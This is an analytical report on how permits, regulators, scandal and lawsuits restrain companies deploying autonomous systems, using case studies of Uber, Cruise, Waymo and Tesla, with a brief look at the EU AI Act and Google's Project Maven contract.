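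Whether a product needs approval depends on what its maker intends it for. A program sold to diagnose eye disease is a medical device, but a general chatbot that answers questions about eye disease usually is not, even if far more people take its advice.

### Chatbots, agents and the EU's AI Act

In the United States and Europe, a company can usually release a general chatbot or an AI agent without government permission. California and the EU impose disclosure and safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but neither requires a permit. China is the main exception. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment and registration before a company launches a public chatbot that could influence opinion, and officials pay particular attention to political content.

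The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general system of control before deployment. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The provider must manage risks, check its data, keep technical records and logs, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, declare that it complies and usually enter it in an EU database.

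For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices. The arrangement is closer to American self-certification for cars than to a Californian permit. Authorities can later order a company to fix or withdraw a system, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to the EU's existing approval laws and excludes military systems. A general-purpose agent is not high-risk merely because it acts alone.

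The Act became law in August 2024. On its original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, with the necessary technical standards late, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Even on the original timetable, the first of these rules would have been in effect for only four months by December 2026.

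| Domain | Approval needed before deployment | Power to stop it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi, California | DMV permits and a CPUC permit | Immediate suspension for an imminent hazard |
| Driverless taxi, Texas | State authorisation based on the company's own statements | Suspension after notice and time to fix the danger |
| Driverless taxi, New York | No permit available for a commercial service | The existing bar |
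| New car model, US federal law | None if it meets the standards | Recall |
| Driverless vehicle, EU | Type approval, plus national rules on where it may operate | Withdrawal of approval, or recall |
| Driverless taxi, Britain | Permit with local consent | Suspension or withdrawal of the permit |
| Pilotless passenger aircraft, China | Separate approval of design, production and operator | Suspension of certificates |
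| AI medical device, US | FDA clearance or approval for most devices that diagnose or treat | Recall, or withdrawal of approval |
| High-risk AI system, EU | Usually the provider's own assessment | Orders to fix or withdraw it, and fines |
| General chatbot or agent, US and EU | Usually none | Lawsuits, fines and regulators' orders |

### Does the law come too late?

Critics of advance regulation say that governments understand AI poorly and act slowly. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer gives several reasons why an authority may struggle to check AI before release. Developers need little visible infrastructure, they can be scattered around the world, and they can combine parts that separate teams built without coordinating. Even an inspector who finds the project may be unable to see a dangerous feature in the finished system. In *Regulatory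 Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield add that governments have too little money to keep up. They cite the US congressional hearings on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data from Facebook for political campaigns, to show how little legislators understood.

These arguments apply better to AI agents than to cars. A small team can build an agent from a freely available model and release it online, but a taxi company needs vehicles, depots and public roads, which an inspector can find. California also began requiring permits early. Tesla got its testing permit in 2014, nine years before Waymo could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

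Slow lawmaking lets a company go ahead if its system is legal until someone bans it, but keeps the system off the market if it is illegal until someone permits it. New York already had a rule about hands on the wheel, so its legislators could keep Waymo's driverless service out without knowing anything about machine learning. They might need to know a good deal more to decide when to allow it.

Old rules can also make companies and regulators spend effort on the wrong risks. California's general rules for hired passenger vehicles include a 19-point inspection, and the driverless-taxi company Zoox had to get an exemption because its vehicle has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed California Public Utilities Commission decision from September, would make such exemptions unnecessary. The EU had the opposite problem with a new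 law, the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Scherer proposes a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Legislators would set only the general aims and leave the technical rules to the agency's specialists. Companies with certified systems would have limited liability for harm. Companies could still deploy uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. That would do little to deter a company without the money to pay damages.

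Clark and Hadfield would keep regulation compulsory but let private regulators compete to provide it. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The private regulators could pay for technical talent and would profit from finding better methods of supervision, but they might also be lenient to keep their clients. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge this danger, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. Governments would need enough expertise of their own to notice when a private regulator was failing, ideally before an accident happened.

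## What ended Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes?

Uber sold its driverless-car unit in December 2020, almost three years after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, fourteen months after one of them dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Uber needed no permit to test in Arizona, but Cruise could not operate in California without one. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of how much a permit requirement restrains companies beyond the effect of public anger, although the cases differ in other ways too.

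### The crash in Tempe

Uber's car was driving itself at 45 mph on the night of 18 March 2018 when Herzberg began to cross the road ahead of it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never predicted her path correctly.

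Uber had programmed its software to wait one second before braking when it detected an imminent collision, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. It relied on the safety driver to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the remaining drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage, even though they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rules on phone use in less than a year. Uber's driverless unit had no safety department. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by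 drugs contributed to it.

Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its cities the day after the crash, before any authority told it to. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing. He had no permit to revoke, because Arizona had never asked Uber to apply for one. Ducey had celebrated the company's arrival in 2016, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*, but now called the crash "an unquestionable failure". Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

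Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. It put a second employee back in each car, kept the factory-fitted emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and set up a safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The company made these changes before the NTSB published its final report in November 2019, although investigators had already discussed the problems with the company.

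Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). The criminal case came too late to explain Uber's halt. It may even have suggested to other companies that the person in the driver's seat would take the blame.

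### Why did Uber sell?

Uber halted testing after Herzberg's death, and for the first week it kept to the halt only because it feared consequences such as lawsuits, a ban or a second death. Governor Ducey's order then made the halt compulsory, but only in Arizona. Fortune (2018) reports that Uber had already stopped in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto too, so it would probably have stopped without the order. Without the public outcry, Ducey would also have had less reason to act against a company he had courted. Uber resumed after nine months, on a single mile of road. Scandal explains all this better than law does, though Uber may also have been thinking of its liability.

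The sale is harder to blame on the crash. In 2019 Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion (Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020)). They would hardly have invested that much if they thought scandal had ruined the programme. By December 2020 the valuation had fallen to $4 billion (Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020)). By then the NTSB had published its findings, but the pandemic had also cut demand for Uber's rides. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, says Uber sold the unit because it never regained trust after the crash and was trying to become profitable.

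Uber did not give up on driverless vehicles when it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, the company that later ran driverless trucks in Texas. Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake, as Chapman and Hull (2020) report in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*. Aurora took over Uber's engineers and technology, so the sale restrained Uber more than it restrained work on the technology.

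### The collision in San Francisco

In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise run its paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire chief had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’*. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to expand as quickly as possible.

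On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. The car's software wrongly classed the impact as a side collision, so the car moved off again to pull over out of traffic, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

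Cruise and GM later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. The lawyers did not interview any regulators and were working for the companies under investigation.

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's executives tried to correct them, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". The company showed reporters a video that left out the dragging. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before that day's first meeting with officials, but Cruise kept showing reporters the incomplete video into the afternoon.

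On 3 October Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV, and the city's transport, police and fire departments. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. In the first three meetings, a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the officials did not ask about it. When the video played properly for the city departments that afternoon, they noticed the movement and asked to see the video again.

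The DMV insists that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The lawyers who ran Cruise's inquiry could not be certain which version Cruise staff had played, but thought the staff had at least tried to show the full one. Two people told the lawyers that an employee had felt relieved after the DMV meeting, and one remembered the words "we dodged a bullet".

Cruise's executives clearly feared a scandal, but that fear led them to argue about blame and say too little about the dragging, while the driverless cars stayed on the road. In terms of the earlier formula for a company's expected costs, they were trying to reduce the chance of bad publicity rather than the chance of another incident.

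### The suspension and the national halt

Cruise ran its driverless service for another three weeks. The California DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit for commercial driverless service with immediate effect. In a second order, it suspended the permit for testing without a driver, but Cruise could still test with a person behind the wheel.

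California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds for suspending Cruise. Officials considered its cars unsafe for the public, because one had tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it and others might respond as badly. They also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing this movement on 3 October. The suspension would last until Cruise showed that it had corrected the deficiencies, and California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit.

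The Los Angeles Times reports that the public also learned about the dragging from the DMV. Much of the scandal therefore came after the legal order, which fits Shapira's view that officials supply the facts people use to judge a company.

Two days later, Cruise also stopped its driverless service in Phoenix, Miami, Houston and Austin. No regulator outside California had ordered this, and Cruise said it wanted to rebuild public trust. But the national halt was voluntary only in the limited sense that many American car recalls are, because NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October and could demand a nationwide recall. On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering the driving systems of 950 vehicles, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision.

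Vogt resigned in November. In December Cruise cut its workforce by 24%, and most of its senior leaders left. Cruise's inquiry, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had meant to mislead officials.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) says the charge concerned a written report that left out the dragging. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which makes a plan to hide the dragging from the agency less likely, but it did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash. The admission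 is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's conclusion. Neither settles what Cruise intended, because companies sometimes accept a charge to end a case, and a law firm may be reluctant to find bad faith in its own clients.

Luu, an engineer who summarised the inquiry's report online, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. On this view, Cruise behaved like an ordinary technology company in an industry where regulators expected much more openness. The same conduct might have gone unpunished at a company that didn't need a permit.

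The collision and the incomplete briefings led to the suspension, and the loss of Cruise's permits made it binding in California. Without the DMV's order, Cruise would probably have kept operating, because it had known the facts for three weeks and still hoped to expand. If the public had not cared, the order would still have stopped the San Francisco service, but Cruise might have kept running elsewhere. Cruise resumed some testing with safety drivers in 2024, but its driverless taxi service never returned in any city.

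Uber, by contrast, had stopped testing within a day of its crash. Its car had struck and killed Herzberg, whereas Cruise could blame another driver for the initial collision. Uber also had no paying passengers in its test cars, so it had less to lose by stopping. Its faster response may therefore not mean that it was the more cautious company.

### Comparing the sums

Cruise paid three penalties, all for what it told officials rather than for the collision itself. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) lists all three.

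| Payment or investment | Amount |
|---|---|
| CPUC settlement over the incomplete account | $112,500 |
| NHTSA penalty for failing to report the crash fully | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine for the false report | $500,000 |
| Total penalties | About $2.1 million |
| Reported settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million to $12 million |
| GM's investment in Cruise | More than $10 billion |

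The CPUC could have fined Cruise up to $1.5 million, depending on how the commission read its rules, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise first offered $75,000 and ended up paying $112,500.

The settlement with the pedestrian was about four to six times the three penalties combined. Fortune (2024) and Bloomberg Law's *GM’s Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (2024) both put it at $8 million to $12 million, citing unnamed sources. Even $12 million was small for GM, which by late 2024 was spending about $2 billion a year on the programme, or roughly the total of the three penalties every nine hours.

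*GM to retreat from robotaxis* (Krisher, 2024) reports that Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses on revenue of less than $500 million. This figure does not measure what the scandal cost, because GM had funded Cruise since 2016 and most of the money was gone before the collision. GM would have lost much of it without the collision, and it kept some of the technology for its own cars.

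Estimating the scandal's cost means comparing Cruise's value after October 2023 with its likely value had the scandal not happened, which requires guessing whether Cruise would ever have made a profit. GM's share price rose about 3% in after-hours trading when the company announced its exit, but this is little evidence of what investors thought the scandal had cost, because they seem to have been glad that GM would stop spending the money.

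### Why did GM give up?

GM (2024) announced on 10 December that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business because of the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Its chief financial officer said GM had spent the past year reviewing its strategy and talking to potential outside investors, but no option had suited its shareholders (S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*). GM would use Cruise's engineers to develop driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving cars for private owners.

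These reasons are plausible. In 2022 Ford had closed Argo AI, the driverless-car company it owned with Volkswagen, because it did not expect a profit for years. Argo had not been through a scandal like Cruise's, which suggests that cost alone can end such a programme. A robotaxi company has to pay people to maintain the cars, deal with damage and help remotely when a car gets stuck. Richard Bishop, an industry consultant, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet but profits were still a long way off.

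But GM already knew robotaxis were expensive. It had lost $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, while Cruise was still expanding. After the halt, GM cut its spending on Cruise but repeatedly said it remained committed. Meanwhile, Waymo kept carrying passengers and entering new cities, so Cruise's year off the road helped create the competition that GM later gave as a reason for leaving.

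Cruise's lost California permit cannot explain the whole delay. The company did not resume driverless service in Houston or Austin either, although Texas did not yet require state authorisation for driverless taxis and Cruise had written the software fix within a month of the collision. Cruise may have feared another accident, or its new managers may have wanted to win back regulators' trust first. NHTSA's investigation was also still open for part of that time.

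The suspension probably brought forward an exit that cost might have forced eventually. It left GM paying for a programme that had almost no income and was falling further behind Waymo, when GM would otherwise have had a working taxi service and some revenue to show outside investors in 2024. The crash and the poor economics reinforced each other, so assigning each a percentage of the blame makes little sense.

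### What might candour have changed?

If Cruise's staff had told every official on 3 October that the car had dragged the woman, the DMV could still have suspended the permits, because its first ground for suspension was that the manoeuvre itself was dangerous. It might even have suspended them sooner.

The DMV could have responded more mildly, as it had in August 2023 after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed. On the day of the October briefings, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss a larger fleet. According to messages in Cruise's inquiry, the DMV already had the full video on 16 October but was still talking about closing the case and then turning to the expansion. The messages also describe officials who were angry because they felt misled. This evidence comes only from Cruise's side,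 but it suggests that the concealment made the suspension more likely.

Alain Kornhauser, who heads Princeton's autonomous vehicle engineering programme, told the Los Angeles Times that engineers could fix the dragging problem, for instance by putting a camera under the car. He thought the cover-up would do more lasting damage, because people forgive odd behaviour by a driverless car if they trust the company. If Cruise had been candid, the DMV might have kept the cars off the road for only a few weeks until the update was ready, or allowed a smaller fleet.

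If Cruise had been candid, it would almost certainly have avoided the $2.1 million in penalties, and some of the managers involved might have kept their jobs. Cruise would still have had to compensate the woman, and GM would still have faced years of losses. If Cruise had returned to the road by early 2024, it might have found an outside investor, or GM might have closed it a year or two later for the same reason Ford closed Argo.

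## What have crashes and regulators changed at Waymo and Tesla?

Waymo and Tesla have both had years of bad publicity about their cars, and both were running driverless taxis in more cities in December 2026 than a year earlier. Incidents have still twice led Waymo to stop using freeways, and have led Tesla to change its driver-assistance software and the names it is sold under. Waymo needs permits to run its driverless taxis in California, while most Teslas have a human driver and need none. Comparing the two companies helps to show what effect a permit requirement has beyond that of bad publicity.

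### Waymo's incidents since 2025

| Incident | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cars passed stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | New software and a recall | Waymo, during a federal investigation |
| A car hit a child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | No recall or restriction on the service | Nobody |
| Cars drove into flooded roads, spring 2026 | A recall, then a halt to service in four cities | Waymo |
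| Cars entered freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | A ten-week halt to freeway rides, and a recall | Waymo |
| Cars entered another construction zone and one tried to pass police, November 2026 | A ban from California's freeways and a halt elsewhere | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere |

Austin's school district counted about twenty cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. It asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off, and Waymo refused. The district could embarrass Waymo but had no power to stop it. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December, after NHTSA had opened an investigation, but some cars still passed buses illegally after the update.

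In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked car near a primary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the collision. NHTSA opened an investigation. American Bazaar (2026) counted six Waymo recalls up to June 2026, none of which concerned this collision. The freeway incidents injured nobody but led to much stricter measures, probably because the cars kept making the same mistake in construction zones, whereas it was not clear that the car in Santa Monica had made one.

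In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because its cars were driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). It had issued a recall for the same problem two weeks earlier.

### The first freeway halt

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. A Waymo safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures.

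On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who wrote online that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo offered a frightened rider three free rides, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

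The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. By 29 June it had installed new software in all of them that made them better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Waymo began driving on freeways again on 25 June, but public rides didn't resume until 29 July, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported.

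Waymo took its cars off the freeways almost three weeks before it decided on a recall, so the recall did not cause the halt. It did put the defect on the public record. But NHTSA does not have to test a software fix before the cars return, so Waymo decided for itself when the new software was good enough.

It is harder to tell how much Waymo feared a scandal. The passenger's post appeared at about the same time as the committee's May decision, so the dates don't show whether the post influenced it. The April restriction is more useful evidence because the Phoenix incidents seem to have attracted little attention at the time. Waymo may simply have thought its cars were unsafe there. It had also seen California suspend Cruise, and it told regulators about the problem, though it called both the halt and the recall voluntary.

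### California's freeway order

Waymo was still expanding in the autumn. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported the latest additions on 27 October, including parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), an officer had to swerve in front of the car, and a video of this spread widely.

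The California DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November and made the decision public on 17 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said Waymo's driverless freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes him as saying this had happened despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents.

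*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the order applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. To resume driverless service there, it must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In July, Waymo could decide when to return to California's freeways, but now it needs the DMV's agreement.

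The order probably made a difference in California. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a construction zone. In November, it was still using freeways the day after the Burlingame incident, when its car met the highway patrol. Waymo might have stopped within a few more days anyway, but the DMV had good reason to doubt that the company's own fix would work, because the previous one had lasted only fourteen weeks.

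### Why did Waymo stop in other states?

By 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other places where it offered them, although California's order did not apply there. Waymo said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Cruise also stopped nationwide within days of a California order, but one of its cars had dragged a woman underneath it. Waymo had not hurt anyone in the November incidents. It also gave up much less by pausing, because it could keep operating on ordinary streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts that service at more than half a million rides a week. A company will accept a restriction more readily if it can keep most of its business.

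Waymo may have made the wider halt partly because its cars in Phoenix use similar software to those in California and could make the same mistake. If one had hit a construction worker the week after California called the cars an imminent hazard, Waymo would have struggled to explain in court or to the public why it had kept operating. NHTSA could also have demanded another recall. The order probably influenced Waymo well beyond California, because it made any later crash more damaging to the company's reputation and more expensive in court.

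In early December the freeway restriction still appeared to be in force, and the DMV had given no date for lifting it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news aggregator, carried a Bloomberg report that Waymo was discussing an employee share sale at a valuation of about $140 billion, up from $126 billion when it raised money in February. The talks might fail, and the valuation covers far more than freeway rides, but it gives no sign of a large reputational penalty among investors.

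### What recalls and lawsuits changed at Tesla

Tesla sells two main driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite their names, both need a driver who watches the road. In early 2022, after NHTSA questioned a plainly illegal function that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a software update.

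The largest recall came in December 2023 and covered just over two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021, after cars using it had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. It concluded that the system did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to add stronger warnings and to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Drivers had to turn on part of the fix themselves and could easily turn it off. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

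Recalls therefore changed the software in millions of Teslas without making the company withdraw either product. A software recall is also cheap for a carmaker that can update its cars over the internet, unlike past recalls, which required owners to take their cars to a garage.

Lawsuits seemed to matter little until 2025. In 2023, two California juries decided for Tesla in cases where the plaintiffs blamed Autopilot for crashes. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone when his car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

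The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The total of $243 million is large for one crash, but it is only about one dollar for every $7,000 of Tesla's market value, which *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) puts at $1.68 trillion on 3 December 2026.

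Even so, the verdict could change Tesla's behaviour if other juries follow it. Tesla settled two similar cases in the following weeks. The trial also gave future plaintiffs useful evidence, because an expert for the victims recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. Shapira expects lawsuits to make this sort of information public. But a damages award does not require a company to redesign anything, and Tesla kept selling its driver assistance after the verdict.

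### California's case against the names

In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed in 2025 and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. That December, the DMV accepted the finding but held off on any suspension to give Tesla time to change its marketing.

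Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla sued to overturn the finding against it. In January it had also stopped including Autopilot in new cars in the United States and Canada, but not necessarily out of caution, since buyers who wanted the car to steer itself now had to pay for Full Self-Driving.

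Years of criticism of its product names were not enough to make Tesla drop "Autopilot", which it kept using until it faced losing its right to sell cars in a large market. The legal threat took more than three years to work, and it changed the product's name far more than what the product did. 刘 reports that Tesla similarly renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China in 2026 and kept the same price.

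### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee in the front seat of each, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla chose to include the employees, whom Texas law did not require. It may have feared a crash in its first week, or its software may have needed human supervision. NHTSA began asking questions within days, after videos showed the cars breaking traffic rules.

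On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Tesla had certified that the car met every federal safety standard that applied to it, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to see how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. If Tesla is wrong, it may need a federal exemption, which would be capped at 2,500 vehicles a year, a serious limit on a car it wants to sell in large numbers.

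The audit has not slowed the service so far. Tesla was operating in six cities in Texas and Florida when NHTSA opened the audit, and in eight by December. It has begun inviting customers to buy a Cybercab, but it planned to sell only a few that month. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), a technical reason for the slow start is that Tesla employees have to move stuck cars by remote control, and the software that would let owners do it is not ready.

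*Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) lists three other federal investigations that were open in September. One concerned crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another covered dozens of cases in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. In the third, NHTSA was asking why Tesla had reported crashes late.

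### Why has publicity restrained Tesla less than Cruise?

Many Tesla customers like FSD despite its bad publicity, and the company had 1.7 million paying FSD users in December 2026. Owners who read about a crash can blame a careless driver and think that they would have paid more attention. Cruise passengers had no control over the car, and worried ones could easily take an ordinary taxi instead. Many customers did turn away from Tesla in 2025 because they disliked the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk, but crashes involving driver assistance have not had a comparable effect on sales.

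Investors also want different things from GM and Tesla. GM's shareholders seemed pleased when it stopped spending money on robotaxis. Much of Tesla's market value depends on the hope that its robotaxis will succeed, so withdrawing them might hurt its share price more than another crash would. When NHTSA's Cybercab audit became public, Tesla's shares fell by more than 5% in early trading to $357.38, a loss of roughly $70 billion. The loss was nearly 300 times the Miami verdict, although it reversed only part of the previous day's rise. Investors were reacting to the risk that a regulator might interfere with the taxis, so the fall gave Tesla a reason to satisfy NHTSA but not to slow down voluntarily. By 3 December the shares had risen 19% from that low to $424.76.

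The human driver also protects Tesla by taking some of the blame for crashes. In the Miami case, the jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla but still put most of the blame on the driver. Cruise had nobody in the car to share the blame. Tesla loses this protection when it runs a taxi without a driver, so its liability for each crash should rise as the service grows.

Tesla has also disclosed little. NHTSA sent it 21 questions about the Cybercab, and Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information. A company may lawfully ask a regulator to keep business secrets confidential, which is very different from Cruise leaving the dragging out of a report. But confidentiality still gives reporters less to write about.

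Permits are probably the biggest difference. Unlike Cruise, Tesla has no driverless permit in California to lose. It offers driverless rides in Texas and Florida, where it is much easier to start. Tesla has had to wait in places where it needs approval. In January 2026 Musk expected Europe and China to approve FSD the next month, and in December he was still hoping for EU-wide approval and for approval in China by the end of the year. Musk's forecasts are often too optimistic, so the law may not have caused the whole delay, but Tesla could not avoid the wait by accepting some bad publicity.

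The comparison with Cruise is incomplete because Tesla's worst crashes happened with a human in the driver's seat. Tesla's own figures, reported in 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), show 10 million driverless miles by December 2026, with no injuries and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October. Tesla has not yet had to decide whether to keep its taxis running after one seriously hurts someone. If that happens in Texas, where the state cannot normally suspend a service at once, the decision may be Tesla's alone for the first few days.

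## Can employees stop military AI contracts?

Google's employees got the company to give up a Pentagon contract in 2018, but they could not stop a much broader one in 2026. No law prevented Google from doing the work in either year, so any restraint had to come from people whose cooperation the company wanted. Employees can learn about a project before it harms anyone, and some care about strangers whom customers and investors would ignore. They can also hurt a company by quitting over its decisions.

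### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help its analysts cope with video from about 1,100 drones. The software labelled buildings and other objects in the footage so that analysts could pick out targets, at first for bombing strikes against the Islamic State. The Intercept reports that Google won a Maven contract that September and tried to conceal it by working through ECS Federal.

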